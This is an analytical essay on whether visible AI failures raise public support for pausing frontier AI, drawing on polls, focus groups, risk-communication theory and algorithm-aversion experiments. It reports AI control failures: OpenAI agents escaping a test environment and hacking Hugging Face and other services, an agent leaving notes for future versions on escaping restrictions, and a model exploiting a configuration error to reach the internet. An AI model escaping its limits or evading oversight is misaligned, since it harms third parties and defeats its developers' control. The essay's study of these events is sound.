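# Does visible AI failure raise public support for pausing frontier development?

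## What the claim says and what would test it

The claim is that when an AI system fails in public, more people come to favour a pause in building the most powerful models. Direct evidence for this is weak, and evidence that any rise in support lasts is weaker still, though people lose trust in a system after they see it fail, and accidents have turned opinion against other technologies.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. People who worry about where that work leads often speak of a "warning shot", a limited failure that leads people to act against a larger danger of the same kind. By this definition, even a severe failure is not a warning shot unless people act on it, so a list of alarming incidents cannot settle whether incidents change minds.

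### What a pause would stop

A pause is a temporary stop, by law or by agreement, to developing AI models above some level of capability. The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

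In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Institute explained that it did not want to halt all AI research or the use of products already on the market. It was addressing the very few organisations able to train models more powerful than GPT-4. When critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, it replied that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Someone can therefore consistently support this kind of pause while using a chatbot every day, and the pause would not directly help people who are fed up with chatbots.

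The laboratories did not stop, as MIT Technology Review noted in *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023).

Two companies held back some of their training in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold that day, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. The company cited a July incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

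OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models altogether. The pause began on 20 September and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found before resuming training.

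Anthropic followed OpenAI, but for a different reason. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It had been due to start in November, so the delay is six weeks or more. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, and will now wait 14 days before using a new one to improve later models. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

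At the start of December 2026, OpenAI is training again and Anthropic's delay will last at least another month. Neither company has done what the 2023 letter asked for. Each acted alone, for a period of weeks, and kept the decision about when to start again.

"Pause" may also be the wrong word for some of this. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slowdown, in which development continues at a lower speed, and he expected that progress would "still seem fast". He rejects a pause outright. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him calling one "infeasible and undesirable", and disagrees. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for a deal with China. Amodei called Anthropic's decision a delay, but a LessWrong post about it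 by StanislavKrym (2026) is titled *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If people who follow AI closely cannot agree on the word, survey respondents probably do not share one meaning either. Pollsters also often ask about slowing down instead of pausing, and answers to one question are poor evidence about the other.

### Three kinds of visible failure

A visible failure is an AI failure that many people experience or hear about. These failures differ widely, so they probably don't all affect public opinion in the same way.

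The most common kind of visible failure is the everyday error, a wrong or absurd output in ordinary use, such as an invented fact. In February 2023 a Microsoft chatbot told a technology journalist to leave his wife, claiming that he loved the chatbot instead (Murray, 2023). A more serious kind is harm to a user, in which a person suffers injury or loss through an AI product. In its answers of 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute pointed to a recent news report of a person who died by suicide after a "conversation" with a chatbot. Such a report establishes that the death followed the conversation. It is harder to establish whether the chatbot caused the death, and readers may well react before that is known.

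In a control failure, an AI system acts outside what its developer or user authorised. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models left a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune did not name the other four in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Someone who sees an everyday error is likely to conclude that AI is incompetent. That gives them good reason to double-check a chatbot's answers, but little reason to fear later models. It could even be a reason to oppose a pause, since a system that gets dates wrong does not seem dangerous enough for governments to stop. When a product harms a user, people would naturally blame the company that sold it and turn to lawsuits, age limits and warnings. A pause on training would not change that product or remove it from the market.

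A pause is a natural remedy for a control failure. The system was able to break in somewhere, and the people in charge of it did not prevent this. People who see that can easily conclude that nobody should build a stronger system until control has caught up. OpenAI's own explanation for its August pause comes close to that reasoning.

People might reason this way, but the kind of failure that makes the best argument for a pause may also reach the fewest people. Users experience everyday errors themselves, whereas a break-in at an AI company is remote and technical, and most people will know of it only from a headline, if at all.

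The boundaries are also less firm than the definitions suggest, because the kind of failure depends on how people interpret the event. One person can see the Microsoft episode as a silly glitch, and another as proof that Microsoft could not steer its own product. About a month later, the signatories of the pause letter warned of systems that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and Murray describes the two events one after the other.

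### Five steps from a failure to a lasting change

For a failure to raise support for a pause in the way the claim supposes, five things have to happen:

1. News of the failure reaches people.
2. They take it as a sign of danger. They could also take it as a joke, or as the fault of one careless company.
3. They trust AI less. This requires spillover, which means judging other AI systems, or AI in general, by the failure of one. Without spillover, people may simply switch to a competitor's product.
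4. They come to favour a pause, when they might have settled for stricter liability or for using AI less themselves.
5. The change lasts after the news coverage has ended.

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. Suppose that news of a failure reaches 60% of adults, and that half of those who hear of it see danger in it (30% of all adults). Half of these come to trust AI less (15%), a third of that group newly favour a pause (5%), and half of those still do six months later (2.5%). Although none of these steps is especially weak, a failure that most of the country heard about has raised support by only 5 percentage points at first and 2.5 after six months. If any one of the fractions were zero, the final figure would be zero too. A failure also cannot convert people who already favour a pause, so there are fewer people left to move where support starts high.

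The third step depends on what "trust" means. A person might come away from a control failure more impressed with AI than before, and want a pause for that reason. The chain still holds in this case if "trust" means confidence that AI will do what people intend and stay within its limits, but not if it means confidence that AI gives correct answers. Survey questions about trust do not always specify which meaning applies.

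A failure can also lead to restraint without changing public opinion. OpenAI held back training twice in 2026 after its models got out of their limits, and said it did so for security reasons. That is a real effect of failure on development, but it isn't evidence of what the public thinks. It could still affect public opinion, since some people will find a company pause reassuring and others will wonder what frightened the company.

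### What each kind of evidence can show

A single poll measures opinion on one date, with one question wording. If 52% of respondents favour a pause a week after some failure, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the failure affected support, because support may already have been 52% the week before.

Even the 52% is approximate. Pollsters question a sample, and a different random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that random sampling alone could produce, usually at 95% confidence, which means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges they calculated would contain the true value. For a simple random sample the margin is

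$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share who gave the answer and $n$ the number of respondents. With $p = 0.52$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this comes to 3.1 percentage points, so the true figure plausibly lies anywhere between 49% and 55%. The margin covers sampling only. A leading question, or a sample that leaves out people who never answer surveys, can put a poll off by much more.

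Detecting a change requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample before and after an event. Both results carry sampling error, and the margin of error on the difference between two polls of 1,000 people is about 4.4 points. A rise from 48% to 52% would fall within that margin, as would the lasting 2.5-point change in the invented example above. A pollster would need roughly 3,100 people in each poll to reduce the margin to 2.5 points. Two ordinary polls that show no significant change are therefore good evidence against a large effect, but a small one remains entirely possible.

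Even if the change is large enough to see, comparing two polls does not identify its cause, because other things happen between them. The difference between a poll from June 2026 and one from December 2026 would reflect the combined effect of the Hugging Face break-in, two pauses at OpenAI, Amodei's calls to slow down, Anthropic's delay, and whatever else people had learned about AI in those months. Growing capability can also raise concern without any failure. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, for example, was based mainly on the speed of progress and the race between laboratories. A shorter gap between the polls reduces this problem, but a short gap leaves the fifth step untested.

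A survey experiment can show whether reading about a failure causes people to change their answers. Researchers randomly assign people to read about either a failure or something neutral, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond sampling error is an effect of the text. But the researchers carry out the first step themselves by showing the news to everyone in one group, and they usually ask their questions minutes later. An experiment can therefore give strong evidence on the second, third and fourth steps while exaggerating the effect the same failure would have in a country where many people never hear of it and the rest soon read about something else.

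Historical cases fill part of this gap. After a nuclear accident or an air crash, researchers can follow real opinion for years, among people whose attention is also on other things. But there are few such cases, each differs from AI in important ways, and it is easy to pick only those that support a preferred conclusion. The Future of Life Institute offered as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, before which scientists had halted a new type of experiment because of its potential hazards. This is a good precedent for researchers agreeing to stop, but it is nearly useless as evidence of how visible failure affects public opinion, because the hazards were still only potential and the scientists themselves decided to stop.

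## How AI failures reach the public and how people read them

Most participants in a set of American focus groups in August 2026 had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). OpenAI had confirmed more than three weeks earlier that its models were responsible. The groups were not a representative sample, but if most participants had not heard of even this incident, news of AI failures may reach fewer people than someone who reads about AI every day would expect. Whether people who hear the news take it as a sign of danger seems to depend heavily on how they hear it and what they already believe.

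### Why attention fades

The standard account of how the public loses interest in a problem is the issue-attention cycle, described by Downs (1972) in *Up and down with ecology*. Downs argued that American attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem is continuing and crucial. A problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays so briefly and then fades from attention, still largely unresolved.

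Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists the cycle's five stages. In the first, a problem exists but attracts little notice. In the second, something causes alarm about the problem and enthusiasm for solving it. In the third, people realise what real progress would cost, and in the fourth, their interest gradually declines. In the last, "post-problem" stage, the issue gets less attention than at its peak, though usually more than before people discovered it.

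Of the proposals for regulating AI, a pause on frontier development would probably lose the most support once people start to consider the drawbacks. Few voters would notice the burden of a rule that makes companies report incidents, but a pause would deprive them of whatever the next models had to offer for as long as it lasted.

Salon (2010) compared several natural disasters and found that news coverage of each one peaked quickly and then quickly declined. Coverage of the earthquake in Haiti was down to perhaps one story a day by the end of April 2010, less than four months after it struck. In The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), the political scientist Danny Hayes argues that journalists move on to fresher stories unless new events draw them back, and that the public turns elsewhere too. A break-in by AI agents could hold attention for longer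 than an earthquake, because investigators release the facts in instalments, each a new event. It could also lose attention sooner, since there is almost nothing to film.

Downs relied on his own perception of the environmental issue rather than on measurements. Peters and Hogwood tested the idea using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity then declined, but in the five areas they compared, it was still on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. An agency that a government sets up while the public is alarmed still has staff and a budget after the public loses interest.

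This measure is crude because it lumps whole decades together, and some of the difference may reflect the growth of the federal government. Still, it suggests that a brief alarm about AI could change policy permanently if a government acted before it faded, even if public support for a pause then returned to its earlier level.

### Why some accidents alarm people more than others

A story can get a lot of attention without frightening people. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. They describe news of an accident passing through "amplification stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station strengthens some parts of the message and weakens or drops others. People then interpret what reaches them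 according to their own values and the views of those around them. "Amplification" here includes making a risk seem smaller. Two of the paper's examples of serious hazards that attract little public interest are indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

The amount of information about a hazard, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises can all increase alarm. Heavy coverage may frighten people even when it is balanced, because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones. Disputes among experts make the public doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and are likely to increase concern among people who already fear it.

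The paper also uses the idea of "signal value", which one of its co-authors, the psychologist Paul Slovic, had written about in 1987. An accident has high signal value when people think it gives them new information about how likely similar or worse accidents are. Slides from Decision Research, Slovic's institute, list Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger as examples. The gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger killed seven, so an accident can have high signal value without a high death toll. In each case, people saw experts lose control of a system that the experts were supposed to understand.

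Kasperson and colleagues argue that a train wreck can kill many people but disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because the public is familiar with trains and thinks it understands them. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or in a genetic engineering laboratory may cause far more concern. People may conclude that nobody understands the risk or that the managers cannot control it, and that worse accidents are likely.

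By this reasoning, an invented fact in a chatbot's answer is now closer to the train wreck. Users know that such errors happen, and their many uneventful conversations may reassure them, as everyday driving does. The Hugging Face break-in is closer to the laboratory accident. It was small by the usual measure of deaths and injuries, but few people understand the system involved, and its developer had failed to contain it.

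One of the paper's examples shows spillover, which the third step of the chain requires. Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination, and ordered its destruction. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%. Consumers had lost confidence in the cheese itself, not just in the Swiss producers. The claim depends a good deal on whether people would react the same way to a chatbot's failure, which this example doesn't establish.

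The framework explains past reactions better than it predicts new ones. Since stations can strengthen or weaken alarm, it is compatible with either a strong or a weak public reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and did not claim that it could yet predict how people would respond to a new risk.

### How the break-ins became public

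News of the Hugging Face break-in came out in pieces over about six weeks. An OpenAI agent began to escape on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, according to a Reuters report quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July but could say only that unknown autonomous agents had carried it out (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). For the next five days the story was about a hacked company, and readers could reasonably have assumed that criminals were responsible.

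On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and an unreleased model. Three days later the company had still not explained how the models had worked together or how its internal controls might have failed. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the investigation was continuing.

In late July Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the Hugging Face attack, and people easily drop that kind of qualification when they retell a story. On 26 August the research institute METR published an independent review. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, the review found that roughly 700 agents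 had attacked Hugging Face over six days in July, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

The story therefore became more alarming over time, and each new detail gave journalists a reason to cover it again. But people who saw only the first report heard about a cyberattack that used AI, with no indication that a developer had lost control of its own models. The incident's signal value comes from that loss of control.

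Disclosures of other break-ins followed, involving Anthropic, Meta, Google and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By October the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) was reporting that some of the most prominent American AI companies had disclosed cyberattacks by agents that seemed to evade human instructions. Repeated incidents make it harder to blame the first on one careless company, which should encourage spillover. They also make each new incident less surprising.

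It is hard to say how much of this reached the public. Engagious recruited its participants by ideology and sex, so its results cannot be used to estimate what percentage of American adults had heard about it. The groups also met on 13 and 20 August, before METR published its review and the number of agents made headlines, so awareness may have risen afterwards. Still, the groups show that people could easily miss OpenAI's admission, or forget it within weeks.

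### What the incident count measures

By October 2026, the AI Incident Database had recorded more than 260 cases worldwide that year in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That is almost one a day. The database is a public catalogue that relies largely on press reports.

Most of the 260 AI failures from 2026 cannot have been visible to many people. Few readers could name even ten. The total is better evidence of how much material journalists had than of how much reached the public.

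A catalogue of press reports is also weak evidence on whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because it grows when more journalists cover AI or more people use AI, even if nothing else changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incidents doubled from 100 to 200 a year while hours of use tripled. Incidents per hour of use would have fallen by a third.

The count also doesn't measure severity, since an attack by 700 agents and a single harmful answer from a chatbot can each count as one incident. The catalogue can include only what somebody reports. Nobody reading the press could have known about the attack until Hugging Face published its statement on 16 July. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, the attack might never have been counted.

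### Proof of danger, security lapse or hype

People who had heard about the break-in disagreed about what it meant. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented incident" and an important moment for AI safety. Michele Catasta, head of AI at the software company Replit, told Forlini that the whole industry should prepare for more such incidents, since what looked like an outlier could become much more common. This is an example of signal value, where people treat one event as evidence about future ones.

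Even so, someone who takes the danger seriously may see information as the urgent need. The experts in Forlini's article asked for more of it rather than demanding a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted the company to share far more detail so that others could learn from what had happened. She also wanted to know more about how AI companies use their own models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript.

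Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, drew a milder conclusion, although his company was the victim. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reported in September that he argued existing cyber laws were enough to govern AI. His argument is reasonable, because breaking into another company's computers was illegal long before AI agents could do it, and a company that lets its software do so can face the consequences. But hacking laws generally concern people who mean to break in, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant to. Punishment after the fact also does little about a system that its developer cannot reliably contain. Delangue also has an interest in avoiding new rules, which could make it harder for his company to distribute openly available AI models.

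A third group thought the story was hype. In late July the columnist at Platformer, a technology newsletter, posted on the social network Bluesky about the agent's notes and was surprised by how hostile the replies were. Some users called the attack a marketing stunt by a company that needed investors to believe in its models. He answers that OpenAI lost control of its models, did not notice for several days, and ended up with law enforcement involved. The order of events supports him. Hugging Face made the attack public, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, which would be unusual for a marketing stunt.

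The columnist concedes that the hype argument is slightly stronger in another version, in which OpenAI might gain by presenting a real security failure as proof of how capable its models are. He doubts that the gain could outweigh the damage of selling a model that might attack other companies. Unlike him, I would distinguish the attack from OpenAI's description of it, because the attack can be entirely real and the description still self-serving.

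Other users objected to saying that an agent "wanted" to escape. They said that a model has no intentions, and that the only intent came from whoever wrote the instructions. This objection tends to shift the blame to OpenAI, and someone who accepts it might well favour lawsuits over a pause. The columnist agrees that AI companies are responsible for their models, but thinks the companies don't fully control them. A related objection was that the models were only imitating the hacker stories and science fiction in their training data. The columnist answers that if training on such fiction can make it come true, people have more reason to worry.

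The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. His evidence comes from replies on one social network, so it cannot show how common the hype reading is. But it shows that the second step can fail among people who know the story well, since the people who replied had heard about the notes and the break-in and concluded that there was little to worry about.

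### What the focus groups responded to

Engagious ran its groups to find out which messages about AI risk persuade people. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they react from moment to moment. The firm held separate tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, first on 28 and 29 July and then on 13 and 20 August.

In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified.

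This is the most direct evidence that a control failure can make ordinary people take larger dangers seriously, but it has many flaws as a test. Engagious does not say how many people took part, who paid for the work, or what the dial scores were. It did not randomly assign people to the scripts. The scripts also differed in more than one way. In the August version, a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been received badly, was replaced with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which was received much better. That version also included an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have contributed to the effect.

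The order of the script also matters. Participants heard about jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children before they heard about Hugging Face. The firm chose this order because it expected familiar complaints to make unfamiliar ones more credible. Someone who reads a headline about a break-in hasn't been prepared in this way.

The policies the groups considered show the limits of the effect better than the firm's summary does. There were six, none of them a pause: government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. In July, before the script mentioned Hugging Face, participants already supported all six, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So the break-in may have changed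 what people feared without much changing what they wanted done.

### Cues from party leaders

Most people will never study the details of a break-in, so they may take their cue from politicians they trust. Kasperson and colleagues expected that when a risk becomes central to a political campaign, it gets more attention, partisans move further apart and their positions harden. Conflict keeps a subject in the news, and Hayes writes in The Monkey Cage that journalists find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus.

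In an October 2026 poll of 1,000 people for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia said the federal government should do more to regulate AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. Support was 82% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. If Hayes is right, such broad agreement could shorten the time AI stories stay in the news.

President Trump had given Republicans a different cue at the end of September, when he and leading figures from six AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which, he said, the companies would "self-police". In a poll that began about a week later, most Republicans still preferred government regulation. Trump's position may have swayed some Republicans, since the gap between the parties was 21 points, but there is no way to tell without the same question from before the accord. Preferring regulation also does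 not imply supporting a pause.

Conservative media also supplied a cue. Townhall, a conservative site, ran Bolt's article under a headline that turned Delangue's view into a case against a "New Regulatory Empire". The wording fits what Engagious heard from conservatives, who accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the concept of "more regulation". Some conservative men also feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which is closer to what advocates of a pause want than any of the firm's six policies.

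Voters may also have different worries from the ones experts discuss. Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican in Georgia, jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend and uses it to plan her travels. She told the newspaper she was scared by how much it might know about her and where that information might go. She wants both government and companies to be accountable. Other voters may not share her concern, but a story about agents escaping from a test environment does not obviously address it.

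### Can any failure serve as a warning shot?

Some people who want AI development restrained expect a failure to win support that arguments have not. Governments find it easier to justify costly rules in response to something that has happened than against a danger that is still hypothetical. A shared event also lets people who were privately worried discover that others are worried too.

The events of 2026 give this view some support. The break-in made catastrophe more plausible to people in the focus groups, as far as such groups can show, and OpenAI held back some of its training. But the accord that followed in Washington was voluntary, and one early response from industry focused on defence rather than restraint. On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's admission, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open tools for defending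 software and AI agents.

The alliance grew out of frustration with restrictions. According to Platformer, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself because the government had made the companies limit what those models could do in cybersecurity. Hugging Face had to use Chinese models instead. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort for open models. Even so, its members could cite a real control failure to argue that defenders needed easier access to powerful AI, rather than to argue for restraint.

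Others, including some who campaign for a pause, think that people will see a failure as a warning only if someone has already explained the danger to them. Accidents are confusing while they are happening. Early reports may name the wrong cause, and by the time investigators find the right one, much of the public has stopped paying attention. On this view, campaigners who rely on a disaster to persuade people are making a mistake.

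The way the Hugging Face story came out fits this quite well. At first outsiders could not tell that the attackers were OpenAI's models, and the scale became clear only in August. The focus groups seem to fit too, since participants became alarmed when a script explained the incident to them. But most of them first learned of the incident from that script, so the focus groups cannot separate the effect of hearing about it from the effect of understanding it. A proper test would give one group the bare facts and another the facts with an explanation. The focus groups also suggest that the preparation need not take long, since a single session was apparently enough.

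The Bluesky users who replied already believed that AI companies exaggerate and that models have no intentions, and they interpreted the break-in accordingly. So preparing people to interpret a failure helps the cause of restraint only if campaigners for restraint do it before others do.

The most pessimistic position is that people will get used to each failure. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, a 2024 essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can see the same event as a warning or as a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. The essay uses the term for events in which nothing bad happens, so a sceptic can always say that the danger was overblown. People then take greater risks, and the pattern becomes obvious only in the report on the eventual disaster.

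The essay's main example is Sydney, the persona of the Microsoft chatbot that told a journalist to leave his wife. Sydney also made threats, which people found funny because it couldn't carry them out. Microsoft patched the behaviour, users made memes and songs about it, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen was still posting "FREE SYDNEY". The essay predicts that early attempts by AI systems to deceive people or gain power will also look amateurish, perhaps even adorable.

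On that last point, the Hugging Face break-in went against the prediction. The agents broke into a real company and, according to Engagious, this horrified participants rather than striking them as adorable. Other parts of the essay hold up better. It anticipated that sceptics would accuse worried people of treating software as human, which is close to what Bluesky users told the columnist. OpenAI's second pause also ended once the company had found and repaired flaws, which a pessimist would call another round of patching.

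It is too early to say whether the public is getting used to break-ins. A better test than a decline in coverage is how worried people are when they hear about each new break-in. If a later incident is about as serious as the first but worries those who hear about it less, the pessimists are probably right that the public is getting used to them. A decline in coverage would not settle the question, because the issue-attention cycle leads us to expect one for almost any story, including stories that still frighten people when they return.

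## What experiments show about trust after an AI error

People who watch an algorithm make mistakes tend to lose confidence in it, and many then rely instead on a person who makes bigger mistakes. Experimenters have shown this several times with real money at stake. They have also shown that one AI's wrongdoing damages people's opinion of other AIs. These findings are fairly good evidence for the third step of the chain, in which people come to trust AI less. The evidence for the fourth step, in which they come to favour a pause, is much weaker and mostly correlational.

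### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it errs less than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in five studies, using a statistical model far simpler than a chatbot. In three of the studies, the model used application data to predict how well business students had done during and after their degree.

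In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. Before making ten forecasts of students' percentile ranks, they chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of a student's true rank would earn them a dollar. Before they chose, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and the last did neither.

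The model's forecasts missed by more than 20 percentiles on average, and people's errors were 15 to 29% larger in the three studies that used this task. In the other two studies, 410 and 1,036 people online ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Even so, seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to bet on it in all four studies that varied what they saw. In one of these, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger, so attachment to their own judgement cannot fully explain the effect.

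The size of the effect varied a lot. One way to compare the studies is to turn their test statistics into a correlation,

$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the choices of two groups differ and $N$ is the number of people in them. Among people who had seen both the model's forecasts and the human's, compared with people who had not seen the model's, this comes to 0.38 in the first study but only 0.15 in the largest. Most people who saw both had watched the model win. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at them, the aversion remained in three of the four studies, but in the smaller airline study it could have been chance.

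Confidence in the model also fell. In the first study, it was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen nothing and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. The drop is about 0.7 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. Seeing a person's errors, which were larger than the model's, reduced confidence in the person in only one of the four studies.

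Some of this loss of confidence was justified. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to give the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it did so for only 6. People who had seen its forecasts expected 15, which was still far too high but much closer. Their mistake was to switch to a worse forecaster. Similarly, a drop in trust after an AI failure may show only that people had expected too much, not that they have turned against AI.

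These were also very mild, everyday errors. They harmed nobody, and no system did anything its developers had not authorised. The studies therefore provide little direct evidence of how people would react to a break-in.

### Why aversion is not general dislike

People often prefer the algorithm before they see any mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that this was true even in the 2015 studies, where people who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. Those studies did not show that people generally dislike algorithms, though later researchers have often cited them as proof of it.

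In the first of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

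Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then moved to 152 would score 0.45. People averaged that score when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a person, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when people forecast song rankings and romantic attraction, although researchers they asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

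The two sets of findings are consistent, because the algorithm in the weight experiment never visibly failed. Its advice was one pound off. People seem to trust algorithms a good deal at first and somewhat less after seeing them make errors. But Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred an expert system's advice after seeing it err.

Giving people some control also makes an imperfect algorithm more acceptable. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict school students' scores on a mathematics test. Everyone learned that a model was available and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was used by 32% of people who couldn't change its forecasts and 76% of those who could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. Those who used the adjustable forecasts changed them by less than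 5 percentiles on average. A further study found that being able to adjust forecasts kept people from losing confidence in the model after it erred.

This finding matters for the fourth step because it suggests that people who are put off by an AI's mistakes may be content with a way to correct it. The political equivalent would be human oversight or a right of appeal, which falls well short of a pause. A control failure might be different, because a promise that people can step in will sound less convincing if an agent has escaped its restrictions. None of these experiments tested that, since the model always stayed within the researchers' limits.

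### How one AI's failure affects the others

Experiments suggest that one AI system's error can reduce trust in other AI systems, much as the recall of Vacherin Mont d'Or hurt cheesemakers who had done nothing wrong. They also suggest that AI systems are at least as vulnerable to this effect as the cheesemakers were.

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report 13 studies with 3,724 participants on AI failures in government. They found that people generalise an AI's failure more broadly than a human's. If an AI makes a wrong decision about someone's welfare benefits, for example, people think worse of other AI systems with similar responsibilities. They are less inclined to think worse of other officials when an official makes the mistake. The researchers favour the explanation that people see algorithms as much alike but know that humans differ.

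This inference makes some sense, because copies of the same software share the same flaws, whereas officials can differ in care and experience. But it gets weaker as the systems become less alike, and a program that allocates benefits may have almost nothing in common with a frontier model.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested how far spillover extends. Participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to blame the damage for its late work, and colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various immoral things.

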